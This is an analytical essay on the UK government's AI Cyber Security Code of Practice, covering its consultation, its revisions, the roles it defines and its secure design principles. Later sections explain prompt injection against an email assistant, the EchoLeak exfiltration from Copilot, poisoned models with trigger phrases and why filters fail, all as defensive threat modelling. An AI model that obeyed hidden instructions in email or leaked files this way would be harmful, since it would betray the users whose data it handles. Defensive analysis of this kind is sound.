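DSIT opened its Call for Views on 15 May 2024, asking 28 questions about its draft of twelve principles and its plan to turn them into a global standard. It expected the code and the standard to give security and certification firms something to test AI products against, and it wanted developers to compete on security. In *Publication of the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, Donelan (2024), then the Secretary of State, told a parliamentary committee that responsibility should lie with developers and operators.

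### The options DSIT turned down

Annex E of the Call for Views lists seven other options DSIT considered. DSIT judged them on value for money, likely effectiveness, obstacles to adoption, side effects, fit with work abroad, fairness to different groups and effect on innovation. The annex gives a short reason for each decision but no scores.

| Option | DSIT's reason for not choosing it |
|---|---|
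| Regulation | The government needed to understand the evidence better, and international consensus had to come first |
| A certification scheme for AI companies | Industry should lead it, once there is international support for the requirements |
| A document in which developers tell customers how they secured a product | It would burden companies, might expose them to liability, and would do less for security than a code |
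| More guidance for developers | The NCSC had just published some, and a code could specify actions for the whole supply chain |
| Guidance for consumers | Consumers should not carry the main burden |
| An awareness campaign | A code would do more, by leaving users with less to do |
| Guidance for businesses | DSIT left this open and asked whether the Code needed it |

The case against the customer document is the least convincing. Most businesses in DSIT's survey had no clear idea what security to expect from AI companies, and a standard disclosure would have given them some information. The worry about liability is also an argument for the document, because a company that may have to answer for a statement has a reason to make it accurate. The Code requires developers to pass some information to operators, but it does not prescribe a standard document that buyers could use to compare products.

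### A general election during the consultation

Donelan's letter gave respondents eight weeks, until 10 July. The prime minister then called a general election for 4 July, and on 24 May DSIT moved the deadline to 9 August, according to its consultation web page, *Cyber security of AI* (2024). techUK complained that officials could not meet industry before the election, that nobody knew whether a new minister would let the consultation continue, and that the extra weeks fell in the summer holidays. The new Labour government continued the consultation, according to DSIT's newsletter. A week before the deadline, DSIT added a note to the web page confirming that the consultation was still open.

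The version of the Call for Views with the later deadline still gave September 2024 as the date for submitting the Code to ETSI, which left less than eight weeks to read the responses and revise the text. DSIT's press release of 31 January 2025 described the submission as still to come, so it was at least four months late. DSIT's response to the consultation does not explain the delay. The planned ETSI documents already had numbers by the time of the press release, so some preparatory work had presumably begun.

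### What 123 responses can show

DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the individuals, 44% worked in cyber security or IT and 20% were academics. Among the 72 organisations that gave a location, 54% had their headquarters in the UK and 26% in North America. Respondents could skip most questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
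|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary code followed by a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Do you agree with the roles the draft defines? | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Is there enough detail to improve security? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Is anything missing from the Code? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Do you agree with the analysis of alternatives? | 98 | 64% | 20% | 15% |
| Would compliance have financial or other effects on you? (organisations only) | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

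Support for individual principles ranged from 83% (supply chains) to 90% (staff awareness). Opposition to each principle was 9% or lower.

These respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe them and not the AI industry as a whole. People who build or sell AI security, or who have strong opinions about it, were probably more likely to respond than a retailer that uses a chatbot. DSIT also does not appear to have weighted the answers, so an individual's response seems to have counted as much as that of techUK, which has over 1,000 member companies.

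Respondents who said "yes" could still have substantial disagreements. For each principle, roughly half or more of the supporters also answered the follow-up question about what they would change. BCS, the professional body for IT, agreed with DSIT's approach but wanted the Code to be mandatory (Penketh, 2024, *Cyber Security of AI Call for views*). techUK broadly supported the principles, but most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

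A consultation like this is more useful for finding faults than for measuring support, because a fault is worth correcting even if only a few people notice it. For example, several respondents pointed out that "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law, and DSIT changed the term to "Data Custodian".

DSIT nevertheless relied on the consultation figures, and misdescribed one of them. It wrote that "a majority indicated that there was sufficient detail" in the draft, but only 45% had said so, and the other 55% said no or did not know. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail. DSIT then cited the level of support as one reason for not adding sub-provisions to the Code. Its other reason, that it did not want to be prescriptive, would have been enough by itself. It did respond to the requests for detail by commissioning the IT company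 Kainos to write the Guide.

In Parliament, the new Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, described respondents as "overwhelmingly supportive" of the two-part plan (UK Parliament's *The Government response to the Call for Views* (2025)). That is fair, given 80% support, but he did not mention the weaker result on detail.

### Still no figures on cost

The consultation did not supply the cost estimates that DSIT's research lacked. About 40 organisations expected the Code to affect them, financially or otherwise, and 35 of them elaborated, but very few gave data. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) gave a typical answer in *Comments from ACCA to DSIT* (2024). It expected the Code to require mostly staff time, with some spending on advisers and on suppliers who would pass on their own costs.

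DSIT replied that it believed the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. This leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the Code would reduce that likelihood. Suppose compliance costs a retailer £20,000 a year and a successful attack would cost it £500,000. The Code would then pay for itself only if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by at least four percentage points. Nobody had the data to tell whether it would, so DSIT's claim was a reasonable guess.

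### What DSIT changed in the text

DSIT revised almost every provision. Many of the edits only clarify or reorder, but some alter what an organisation has to do.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | DSIT's final Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Organisations *shall* review the content at least every six months | They *shall* review it regularly, for example when substantial new threats emerge |
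| Safeguards on model outputs | Developers and operators *shall* provide them through non-AI components and processes | No direct equivalent; they *should* enable human oversight |
| Restoring a system | Operators *shall* be able to return to a known good state | Operators *should* ensure that they can |
| Public training data | Developers *shall* validate that it will not compromise security | Developers *shall* document where it came from and how they used it |
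| Cryptographic hashes | Developers *should* include them in their documentation | Developers *shall* release them for components they share |
| Adversarial testing | Evaluations *should* involve red teaming or something similar | Operators *shall* test before deployment; no mention of red teaming |
| Logs | Operators *should* log all inputs and outputs | Operators *shall* log system and user actions |
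| New functions | Developers *shall* inform end-users and let them opt out | Operators *shall* inform end-users of security-relevant updates; no opt-out |
| End of life | No principle | Principle 13, on disposing of data and models |

DSIT dropped the six-monthly review when it removed all fixed periods from the training provisions to make them less prescriptive. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) (2024), in *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI*, had wanted reviews at least that often. An auditor can check whether six months have passed, but "regularly" would probably allow the retailer to update its training only once a year.

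DSIT cut the draft's provisions on red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, because some respondents found them too detailed and because there was no agreed international framework for it. Booth and Woolslayer recount in *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, had recommended red teaming, independent testing and programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. The final text still recommends independent testers, and it requires a vulnerability disclosure policy, just as the draft had required a disclosure process. The lack of an agreed framework is a good reason not to require red teaming but a weaker reason to stop recommending it, since the draft had accepted any form of adversarial testing.

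Hashes are a clear improvement. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. The retailer can compute the hash of a model it downloads and compare it with the one the developer released. A techUK member had asked what the hashes in the draft were for, and the final provision 8.1.2 explains that they let others verify that a component is authentic. Hashes cannot show whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

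DSIT made the Code's approach to data poisoning more realistic. In the draft, it told developers to validate public training data, which may consist of billions of web pages. No known check would reliably find a few malicious pages among them. In the final provision 8.2, DSIT instead asks developers to record their sources, so that if they later hear a website was poisoned, they can find out whether the model was trained on it. Developers still have to check and sanitise their data under provision 5.4.1.

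DSIT lowered the provision on restoring a known good state "to reflect feedback", without saying what the feedback was. One techUK member had warned that an older version of a system may be open to newer attacks, and that an attacker might force a rollback to exploit this. That risk is a good reason to check the old version before restoring it, but it only weakly supports making the ability to restore it optional. Provision 6.5 still requires operators to create and test a recovery plan, and it is hard to see what the retailer's plan would contain if the retailer had no clean version to restore.

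The most serious loss is probably the requirement for safeguards around a model's outputs. In the retailer's case, such a safeguard could be an ordinary program that removes any unfamiliar web address from the chatbot's answers before a customer sees them. A hidden instruction in a supplier's manual may cause the model to recommend a false payment site, but the program would still remove the address. DSIT rewrote this part of the Code, principle 4, because some respondents had misread its purpose and others thought it too burdensome. The new version concentrates on human oversight, which is of little use when a chatbot answers thousands of customers a day. Provision 2.2, also new, requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but does not specify how.

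DSIT's response is not always a reliable guide to these changes. It describes the edit to the logging provision as slight and does not mention that "should" became "shall". The new wording is also vaguer, so the retailer might record that a customer asked a question without keeping the question itself, which would make a prompt injection hard to reconstruct. Privacy may have been a consideration, since the IET and a techUK member had both raised it.

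The response also gives wrong numbers for some provisions. It places the record of training data under principle 7, but the published Code has it under principle 8. Its mistake about provision 3.4, on continuous monitoring, probably has a similar cause. DSIT actually raised a different draft provision to "shall", the one on applying controls to known risks, which is now 3.1.3. The response appears to have swapped the two provisions' new numbers.

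Fewer than 15% of respondents to the relevant question suggested the addition that became Principle 13. DSIT added it partly to match international definitions of the AI lifecycle, which can include the end of a system's life. Many of the other proposed additions concerned ethics, bias or safety, and DSIT rejected them as outside the Code's scope.

### Objections from those who wanted less, or more

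techUK's members made the most thorough case against a new code. Most of them wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing security standards to AI, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security, and to add to those standards only where AI creates a new problem. The IET also wanted the work to address only the gaps. It would have preferred a flexible framework to a code, partly because the draft treated basic and advanced AI alike and did not separate critical systems from consumer apps.

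techUK added that the draft was an awkward hybrid. By the conventions of the UK's national standards body, a code of practice contains recommendations, so a code full of requirements is really a standard. As a standard, however, techUK's members thought it too immature and short of practical detail.

Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert on the BCS panel, disagreed about the need, arguing that there is a recognised baseline for securing a Windows server but none for a machine-learning model, even of a type that is decades old. He has a point, because a general security standard will not cover what the retailer should ask about a model's training data. But his argument supports a shorter document than the one DSIT wrote. He also wanted a principle called "secure your model", possibly with defined levels of hardening against attack, but DSIT did not add one.

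DSIT answered the critics by pointing to the 80% support and promising to stay active in other standards bodies. It also made some concessions. Each principle now begins with references to related standards and publications, and the training provisions refer to an organisation's existing programme instead of seeming to require a separate one.

Other respondents thought the proposal too weak. Steve Sands, who chairs BCS's information security group, said that a substantial part of the market will ignore any voluntary code. BCS wanted mandatory breach reporting and quarterly risk reports. Some techUK members doubted that a voluntary code would influence the companies that most needed it, and cited the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as an example of regulation that changes behaviour.

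DSIT cited the 80% support for its plan in reply, but this figure does not show that respondents preferred a voluntary code to a mandatory one. The questionnaire asked whether they agreed with a voluntary code leading to a standard, and did not ask separately whether the requirements should be binding. BCS wanted a mandatory code but answered yes, so it is presumably part of the 80%. DSIT gave better reasons in Annex E. It also adopted principle 13 without majority support, so it was willing to judge some proposals on their merits.

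The complaint about too many codes was partly about how they fit together. techUK argued that creating AI is creating software, so the software code should be a subset of the AI code, yet the two drafts had almost completely different principles and companies would have to work out where they overlapped. DSIT kept the codes separate.

Hardly anyone disputed the shortage of skills. The IET cited its 2023 survey, in which 31% of employers said AI would be important to growth in their sector, and half of those said they lacked the necessary skills. techUK saw a large shortage of testing skills in particular, and feared that a separate national code would spread the few available experts even more thinly. ACCA was concerned about small firms, which have less money and expertise.

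DSIT responded with the Guide, support for existing training programmes, and new questions on AI in its next survey of cyber skills. A study it had commissioned of the UK market also found a significant number of companies offering services that correspond to parts of the Code. These companies can help a bank or a large retailer, but a firm with ten employees may be unable to afford them and have to rely on the Guide.

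## Who must do what: the five roles

Before a small firm can follow the Code, it has to work out which provisions apply to it. That depends on its role, and DSIT defines five roles in the final Code:

- A Developer is any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system.
- A System Operator is any business or organisation responsible for embedding or deploying an AI model and system in its infrastructure. A company that does this for clients under contract also counts.
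- A Data Custodian is any business, organisation or individual that controls permissions for the data an AI system needs, and the integrity of that data. Whoever sets the policies for using the data is a Data Custodian too.
- An End-user is an employee or UK consumer who uses an AI system for any purpose.
- Affected Entities are people and technologies that an AI system touches without their necessarily using it. This is the apparent intention, though the actual wording is different.

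An organisation can hold several roles for the same system, and several organisations can share a role. The roles are the same for proprietary and open-source models.

DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains that "Data Custodians" replaced the draft's "data controllers", a term with its own meaning in data protection law. In law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data. The Code's role is about who can open, change or vouch for data, personal or not. A contractor that manages access to a hospital's files may be a Data Custodian without being a controller in law. If the Code had kept the draft's term, companies could easily have assumed that settling the legal question also settled their duties under the Code.

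DSIT also added "adapting" to the definition of a Developer to reflect the open-source market. The draft covered only those who created a model or system, so a company that downloaded a free model and trained it further could have argued that it was not a Developer. The wider definition makes sense for security because whoever trains a model further chooses new training data, which may include poisoned material that the original developer never saw.

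It is less clear how much change counts as adapting. In a footnote to the response, DSIT describes AI developers as those who "design, build, train, adapt, or combine" models and applications. By that description, connecting someone else's model to your own database could count. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (the Guide), published with the Code, likewise describes a hospital "developing and using" a chatbot that runs on an outside provider's model. An organisation that does more than switch on a finished product should probably assume it is a Developer.

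DSIT's table of typical cases helps only a little. In the draft, DSIT stated which organisations were Developers or System Operators, but in the final version it says only what they are "likely to be". One entry classes an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as a Developer, but under the definitions an organisation that both creates and deploys a system is also a System Operator. The definitions are the safer guide, because otherwise nobody would have the operator's duties for that system.

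### An open model in a hospital

Suppose a lab releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An integrator, which builds products from other firms' models, trains it further on a hospital's old clinic letters to make a tool that summarises a patient's record before an appointment. The hospital runs the tool on its own servers and connects it to its patient records, and clinicians read the summaries.

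| Who | Roles | Main requirements ("shall") |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Developer; Data Custodian for its own training data | Test the model before release (9.1); record where public training data came from (8.2); supply security updates where possible (11.1) |
| The integrator | Developer; Data Custodian for its copy of the letters | Assess the risks of using the lab's model (2.4); re-run evaluations on it (7.3); protect the letters (5.4); test the finished tool (9.1) |
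| The hospital | System Operator; Data Custodian for its letters and records | Limit the tool's access to other systems (2.6); test before deployment (9.2); tell clinicians how the tool uses data (10.1); log activity (12.1) |
| The clinicians | End-users | Protect sensitive data (5.4) |
| The patients | Probably Affected Entities | None |

If the hospital's own staff train the model, the hospital becomes a Developer. If the integrator installs the tool under contract, it becomes a System Operator alongside the hospital. DSIT does not explain how two operators of one system should divide a job such as logging, so they would have to settle it in their contract. The European Standard also counts a business as a System Operator if it is responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. The Code's definition does not mention maintenance, so an integrator that only maintains the tool is an operator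 under the European Standard but perhaps not under the Code.

The hospital's two roles can conflict. As System Operator, it wants a useful tool, which may mean giving it more data. As Data Custodian, it has to ensure that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the data used to train the system (provision 2.5). DSIT does not require the hospital to give these roles to different people, though doing so would be wise. Read literally, this part of 2.5 covers only the clinic letters used for training. The patient records that the tool looks up each day are not training data, so for those the hospital has to rely on other provisions, such as the limits on access in 2.6.

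Every principle except the tenth has a line under its title listing the roles to which it "primarily applies". These lines are not fully reliable, so the hospital has to read every provision. The line under principle 13 leaves out Data Custodians, although both of the principle's provisions require their involvement. The line under principle 2 also omits them, although provision 2.5 places a requirement on them. Principle 7 lists them under its title but not in any of its provisions.

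### How warnings and updates reach the clinicians

If the lab discovers that a certain phrase in a letter makes the model leave allergies out of its summaries, and it cannot fix this, provision 3.2 requires it to tell System Operators, who must then tell End-users. DSIT recommends that the warning describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it. Other security information follows a similar route, but sharing it is not always compulsory.

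| Information | Developer to System Operator | System Operator to End-user |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the Developer cannot resolve (3.2) | Shall | Shall |
| Design records and maintenance plans (8.1) | Should | No duty |
| Test findings (9.3) | Should | No duty |
| Where and how the system uses, accesses and stores data (10.1) | Shall, if the Developer is a separate organisation | Shall |
| Security updates (11.1) | Shall, where possible | Shall |

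DSIT's draft had Developers inform End-users directly about unresolved threats and updates. It is usually better to send this information through the operator, because the lab does not know who the clinicians are, while the hospital can turn a technical bulletin into an instruction to check the allergy list before prescribing. But if the hospital fails to pass the warning on, the clinicians may never hear of it.

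The route also has a gap between the lab and the integrator. These provisions require or recommend that Developers inform System Operators, and 8.1 adds Data Custodians, but none mentions other Developers. The lab therefore has no clear duty to warn the integrator unless the integrator is also an operator, although it does have a duty to warn the hospital, which it may never have heard of. The draft was better because it required Developers who could not provide an update to have a way of alerting the wider community, "particularly customers and other Developers". In the final text they need only "mechanisms and contingency plans" to mitigate the risk. The integrator can partly protect itself by investigating the model before using it, but that will not reveal a flaw the lab discovers a year later.

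The other weakness is that the lab and the integrator may keep their test results to themselves. The hospital has to test the tool before deployment, so it could spend its limited time repeating their tests and miss a known problem. DSIT recommended sharing design records rather than requiring it, because of unspecified "potential complexities" for some Developers. Provision 10.2 partly makes up for this by requiring an outside Developer to supply the information an operator needs to write guidance for End-users, including guidance on the system's limitations and likely failures.

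If the documentation is still poor, the hospital can use the model anyway, but under 7.2 it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the justification with End-users. This is a reasonable fallback when there is no better supplier, but a hospital could also use it to excuse a convenient purchase.

Few provisions require anyone to send information the other way. A clinician who notices missing allergies may tell the hospital, since organisations should encourage staff to report risks. The hospital can then use the integrator's published vulnerability reporting process, but the Code does not require it to. Clinicians are often the first to see that something is wrong, and the integrator may have sold the same tool to twenty other hospitals.

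### Where the roles fit badly

Companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are "not likely to be in scope", though DSIT expects the software and governance codes to cover them. If the hospital buys its tool from such a reseller, the reseller may be the only company that knows both the integrator and the hospital, but the Code does not require it to forward a warning. The hospital should also ensure that its outside providers follow the Code, even though the Code does not apply to the reseller. The best remedy is probably a clause in the sales contract. ETSI left the table of typical cases out of the European Standard, but a pure reseller does not fit the standard's definitions either.

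Open-source developers are in scope, but some of the duties make little sense for them. A lab that publishes a model for download cannot notify operators it does not know, or limit how fast they query copies on their own machines. It also never sees the hospital's data, so it can hardly explain where the hospital stores it. DSIT acknowledges in the Code that some provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models and refers readers to the Guide for details. The Guide scales some measures down, for example by suggesting self-training for a small organisation that releases a language model. In the European Standard, a provision on checking data refers readers to the clause on infrastructure for "relevant provisions for open source", but that clause does not mention open source.

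Individuals can be Developers too, and the only exemption is for academics whose systems nobody will deploy. A hobbyist who uploads an adapted model would need an incident management plan and a vulnerability disclosure policy to comply. Few hobbyists will do this, and they face no penalty because the Code is voluntary. Any hospital that wants to use the model then has to justify doing so.

The Code defines Affected Entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, which looks like a drafting mistake. A patient who receives the wrong drug because a summary omitted an allergy is directly affected, so on a literal reading that patient has no role. DSIT created the group after respondents pointed out that "end-user" left out people and technologies affected by AI. *BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT's submission* (Penketh, 2024), for example, had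 asked for "Society at Large" as a stakeholder. DSIT presumably meant to include people affected directly or indirectly. The UK government (2024) had already corrected the draft's table of roles because it "contained some incorrect text", but the phrase "not directly affected" remains in both ETSI documents.

The mistake does little practical harm, because Affected Entities get little from the Code. Only provision 10.3 mentions them, recommending that Developers and System Operators support them during and after a cyber incident. The process for this should be set out in contracts with End-users, to which patients are not party.

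End-users have acquired a duty that is hard to apply. The draft stated that they were "not expected or required to implement this Code". DSIT deleted that sentence, and provision 5.4 now requires End-users, along with Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. The change was probably deliberate, because DSIT reported feedback that some end-users have clear responsibilities. The duty is sensible for clinicians, who should not share passwords or paste a patient's record into an unapproved chatbot. Their hospital can put this in its staff rules. The duty means much less for a member of the public who asks a retailer's chatbot about a kettle. That person has probably never heard of the Code, and no auditor could check whether they comply.

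Some systems have no obvious End-user. The IET asked whether the end-user of an autonomous farm vehicle would be its driver or its operator, and the final definitions do not settle this. Suppose the hospital lets its booking software act on the summaries without a clinician reading them. Only employees and consumers can be End-users, so the software does not qualify and the hospital may have nobody to warn. This problem will come up more often as organisations hand routine work to AI agents.

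The most serious difficulty is that some System Operators have little bargaining power. A System Operator has to tell End-users how the system uses their data, which it may know only if its supplier explains. The Code requires an outside Developer to provide this explanation, but a Developer that has not adopted the Code can ignore a request for it. A large hospital group might make this information a condition of purchase, but a village clinic using a big company's model will probably have to accept the standard terms. The clinic could then miss a requirement through no fault of its own, and its only alternative may be another supplier.

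The IET expected smaller firms to struggle with the supply chain principle and asked for them to be given support. It also wanted the text to say clearly that no party may pass its duties, along with the risks, to another. DSIT did not add such a rule, so a strong supplier can still use its contract to push work onto a weak customer. Customers may do better by buying together than by negotiating alone. ETSI's version of the Guide, TR 104 128, is also for organisations planning to buy AI services, and its guidance on each provision gives them a common list of questions. A supplier that refuses to answer one customer may answer if many ask the same questions.

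### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

An integrator that sells its tool in London and Paris also has to know its role under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's two main roles are the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses a system in its work. Penketh records that Adam Leon Smith of the BCS panel had suggested a mapping between these and the Code's roles. DSIT did not include one, but ETSI (2025) added one to the Technical Specification in April 2025 and kept it in the European Standard.

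According to ETSI, Developers can be providers when they place a system on the market or put it into service. System Operators can be deployers, and also providers if they change the system. For a hospital in Paris, the integrator would normally be the provider and the hospital the deployer. If the hospital later retrained the tool, it would become a Developer under the standard and might become a provider under the Act.

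ETSI's roles do not exactly match those in the EU AI Act. ETSI's wording on making changes is broader than the Act's. Under the Act, a deployer takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system only in certain cases, such as when it substantially modifies the system. A hospital that only rewrites the tool's system prompt may therefore have adapted it in the Code's sense without legally becoming a provider. ETSI gives no equivalent in the Act for Data Custodians, End-users or Affected Entities. The reseller is probably outside the Code but may have legal duties in the EU as a distributor.

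## Secure design: principles 1 to 4

Principles 1 to 4 contain 26 provisions. Of these, 18 include a requirement and 8 contain only recommendations. Most of the requirements are for activities an organisation can document, such as training staff or analysing threats. Provision 2.2 instead requires a result, that the system withstands attack, and nobody knows how to guarantee this for a language model.

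### Training staff

Principle 1 addresses employees who fail to recognise an attack or accidentally build in a weakness. Organisations shall include AI in their security training, and shall tailor that training to people's jobs and keep it up to date. They shall also require all staff to stay aware of the latest AI threats, and shall train developers in secure coding for AI. The only recommendation is to spread updates through several channels, such as newsletters and bulletins.

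"All staff" is broader than it needs to be, because read literally it includes employees such as the retailer's van drivers, who don't need to keep up with vulnerabilities in language models. The Technical Report developed from the Guide, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is more realistic. It suggests that large organisations review their material at least once a year and that small ones log important developments and discuss them. Small firms can also train their programmers through code reviews and mentoring.

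An organisation could show compliance with a syllabus marked with its date, attendance records and a list matching courses to jobs. These would prove that training took place, but not that anyone learned from it. A better test, which the Code does not require, would be to show the retailer's programmers a design that pastes customers' emails straight into a prompt and see whether they spot the problem. Training content also goes out of date quickly. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, already advises firms to update their training for AI agents.

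### Designing for security

ETSI gives example measures for the provisions but does not explain how to verify compliance, so the last column below lists what an assessor could reasonably ask to see.

| Provision | What it demands | Failure it answers | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Assess the business need and the AI risks before deciding to create a system (*shall*) | A risky system that nobody needed | A dated assessment that considers simpler options |
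| 2.1.1 | Involve an in-house Data Custodian in deciding what data to use (*shall*) | Sensitive data in a model without its keeper's knowledge | Minutes or a sign-off |
| 2.2 | Design systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure (*shall*) | Prompt injection, evasion, crashes | A test result for each control |
| 2.3 | Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts (*shall*) | Changes that nobody can trace after an incident | Version histories and protected logs |
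| 2.4 | Assess the AI risks of external components (*shall*) | A tampered model or software package | Records of origin, file checks and scans |
| 2.5 | Match the system's use to the sensitivity of its training data (*shall*) | A public chatbot trained on private files | The Data Custodian's review |
| 2.5.1 | Encourage employees to report risks (*should*) | Known problems that never reach a manager | A reporting channel that people use |
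| 2.6 | Grant only the permissions the function needs (*shall*) | A small error or attack that does great damage | A list of permissions with a reason for each |
| 2.7 | Check outside providers (*shall*) and ensure they follow the Code (*should*) | A careless supplier | Completed checks and contract terms |

Provision 2.1 is probably the easiest protection to apply, because the assessment can end in a decision not to use a language model. ETSI suggests considering a task-specific algorithm where a chatbot would only write simple summaries or detect the mood of a text. If the retailer wants to sort its email into orders and complaints, a small classifier might be enough, since it could not send email even if it mislabelled some messages.

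However, provision 2.1 applies to a decision to *create* a system. A retailer that buys a finished assistant could argue that it has created nothing. It would then have to assess the product under 2.4 and 2.7, which cover the supplier's security but not whether the retailer needs the product.

### A threat model for an email assistant

Principle 3 requires organisations to analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks (3.1), and to do so again when they introduce or change a setting (3.1.1). Operators shall apply controls to the risks they find (3.1.3). The principle also recommends getting assurance from outside parties responsible for a risk (3.3) and monitoring the infrastructure continuously (3.4).

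Provision 3.1 also recommends covering attacks specific to AI, "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". These examples omit prompt injection, which is a more pressing threat for most firms that use a chatbot. A small firm that worked only from the provision's wording could miss prompt injection.

Suppose the retailer gives its purchasing team an assistant that runs on another company's language model. It reads the team's mailbox, searches old messages and supplier contracts, and sends replies. The assets include the confidential prices in those contracts, personal details of staff, and the payments and deliveries that suppliers and colleagues set in motion when they receive a message from the team's address. A first threat model might look like this:

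| Attacker | Way in | Aim | Controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Hidden instructions in an email or attachment | Get the assistant to send out contract prices | No access to contracts while it handles a stranger's email; an employee approves replies | The employee approves a harmful reply |
| A criminal using a supplier's account | A message in a genuine conversation | Redirect a payment | No access to payment records; staff confirm new bank details by phone | Staff skip the call |
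| A thief with an employee's password | The assistant's search function | Find valuable files quickly | Two-step login; alerts on unusual searches | Theft before anyone reacts |
| A disgruntled employee | The system prompt | Copy messages to an outside address | Few people can edit the prompt; a log records each edit; the mail server blocks unapproved addresses | One of those few people misuses the access |
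| Someone who tampers with the model | Poisoned training data or a fake download | Plant behaviour that a certain phrase triggers | Checks on the supplier and the file; the limits above | The trigger survives testing |

For the retailer, evidence of compliance would be a document like this with a date, an owner and a test for each control. The stranger is the most worrying attacker because they need only the team's email address. EchoLeak, a vulnerability discovered in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in June 2025, allowed this kind of attack. According to the security blog Hive Security, an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak files from the user's OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams during a routine summary, without the user opening the message. The vulnerability had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

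### Permissions and spare functions

Under provision 2.6, the retailer may give the assistant only the permissions its function requires. Which permissions qualify depends heavily on how the retailer describes that function. A broad description such as "help with email" could justify access to almost everything. A narrower one, such as "draft replies to suppliers' questions about deliveries", would justify reading delivery messages and order records and saving drafts, but not sending or deleting messages, creating forwarding rules or opening contracts. An assessor should therefore check that the description is specific before reviewing the permissions.

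If the assistant has to send messages, the retailer might allow it to reply only to the person who wrote. This doesn't help if that person is the attacker, because the reply would deliver the stolen prices to them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* recommends a stricter rule that came out of a discussion on X: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger may not search the retailer's contracts, so the assistant may not search them either while it handles the stranger's email. This makes the assistant less useful, because it could answer a new supplier's question only from files that the retailer is willing to show to anyone.

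Under provision 3.1.2, Developers shall manage the risks of a model's superfluous functions. DSIT gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the purchasing assistant needs only text, its developer should switch off image input. Otherwise an attacker could put an instruction in a picture of a letterhead, where a filter that scans text would not find it. But "manage" is weaker than "remove", so a developer could probably keep the function and record its reasons. The provision does not bind System Operators. If the retailer buys a finished assistant with no switch for images, it has to rely on its own controls or choose another product.

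### What "withstand" can mean

ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. This includes prompt injection, so provision 2.2 requires systems to withstand it. On 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted the European Standard, the NCSC published an analysis by David C, its technical director for platforms research, explaining why systems may never be able to withstand prompt injection fully.

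He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data in advance, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as data. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts what comes next in a single stretch of text.

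Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. David C thinks these techniques can make an attack harder, but he warns against relying on a list of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always reword the instruction. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

He gives no success rates. These depend on the model, its defences and the attacker's persistence, and even a low rate can be misleading. If an injected email succeeds once in a hundred tries and each try is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending them costs almost nothing.

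ETSI's guide explains provision 2.2 by saying that organisations cannot always prevent breaches and have to plan for them. Its suggested measures include monitoring and recovery as well as prevention. This suggests a better reading of "withstand" than the two extremes. If no attack could ever succeed, hardly any assistant that reads strangers' email could comply, and if the developer only had to make an effort, the provision would require almost nothing. The provision also applies to the whole AI system, so a system can withstand an attack that fools its model if the ordinary software around the model blocks the harmful action.

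This reading is compatible with the warning in provision 3.4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. Provision 2.2 still applies, but because some risk will remain, an assessor should not fail a system merely because one injection succeeded.

The assessor should probably fail a version of the purchasing assistant that falls for only 1 injected email in 100 but can send any file to any address. A version that falls for 1 in 5 could pass if it can only save drafts and cannot open contracts. The report should state which attacks the testers tried, how often and when, the worst outcome of a successful attack, and which manager accepted that risk. If the business cannot tolerate that outcome, the task may not be a good use for a language model, as David C writes.

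Not every assessor using ETSI's guide would reach this result. For chatbots, the guide gives the example of validating inputs "to prevent prompt injection attacks", so a developer could install a filter and consider 2.2 met. David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. DSIT's 2024 draft contained a similar requirement, for non-AI safeguards on outputs, which DSIT later dropped. There is a good case for restoring it in the next edition of the standard.

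### When a person is the safeguard

Principle 4 is meant to keep a person responsible for what a system does. It addresses failures such as an employee approving an output they don't understand. Four of its five provisions are recommendations: building in the means for human oversight (4.1), making outputs easy to assess (4.2), verifying that the Data Custodian's security controls are in place (4.4) and telling End-users which uses are prohibited (4.5).

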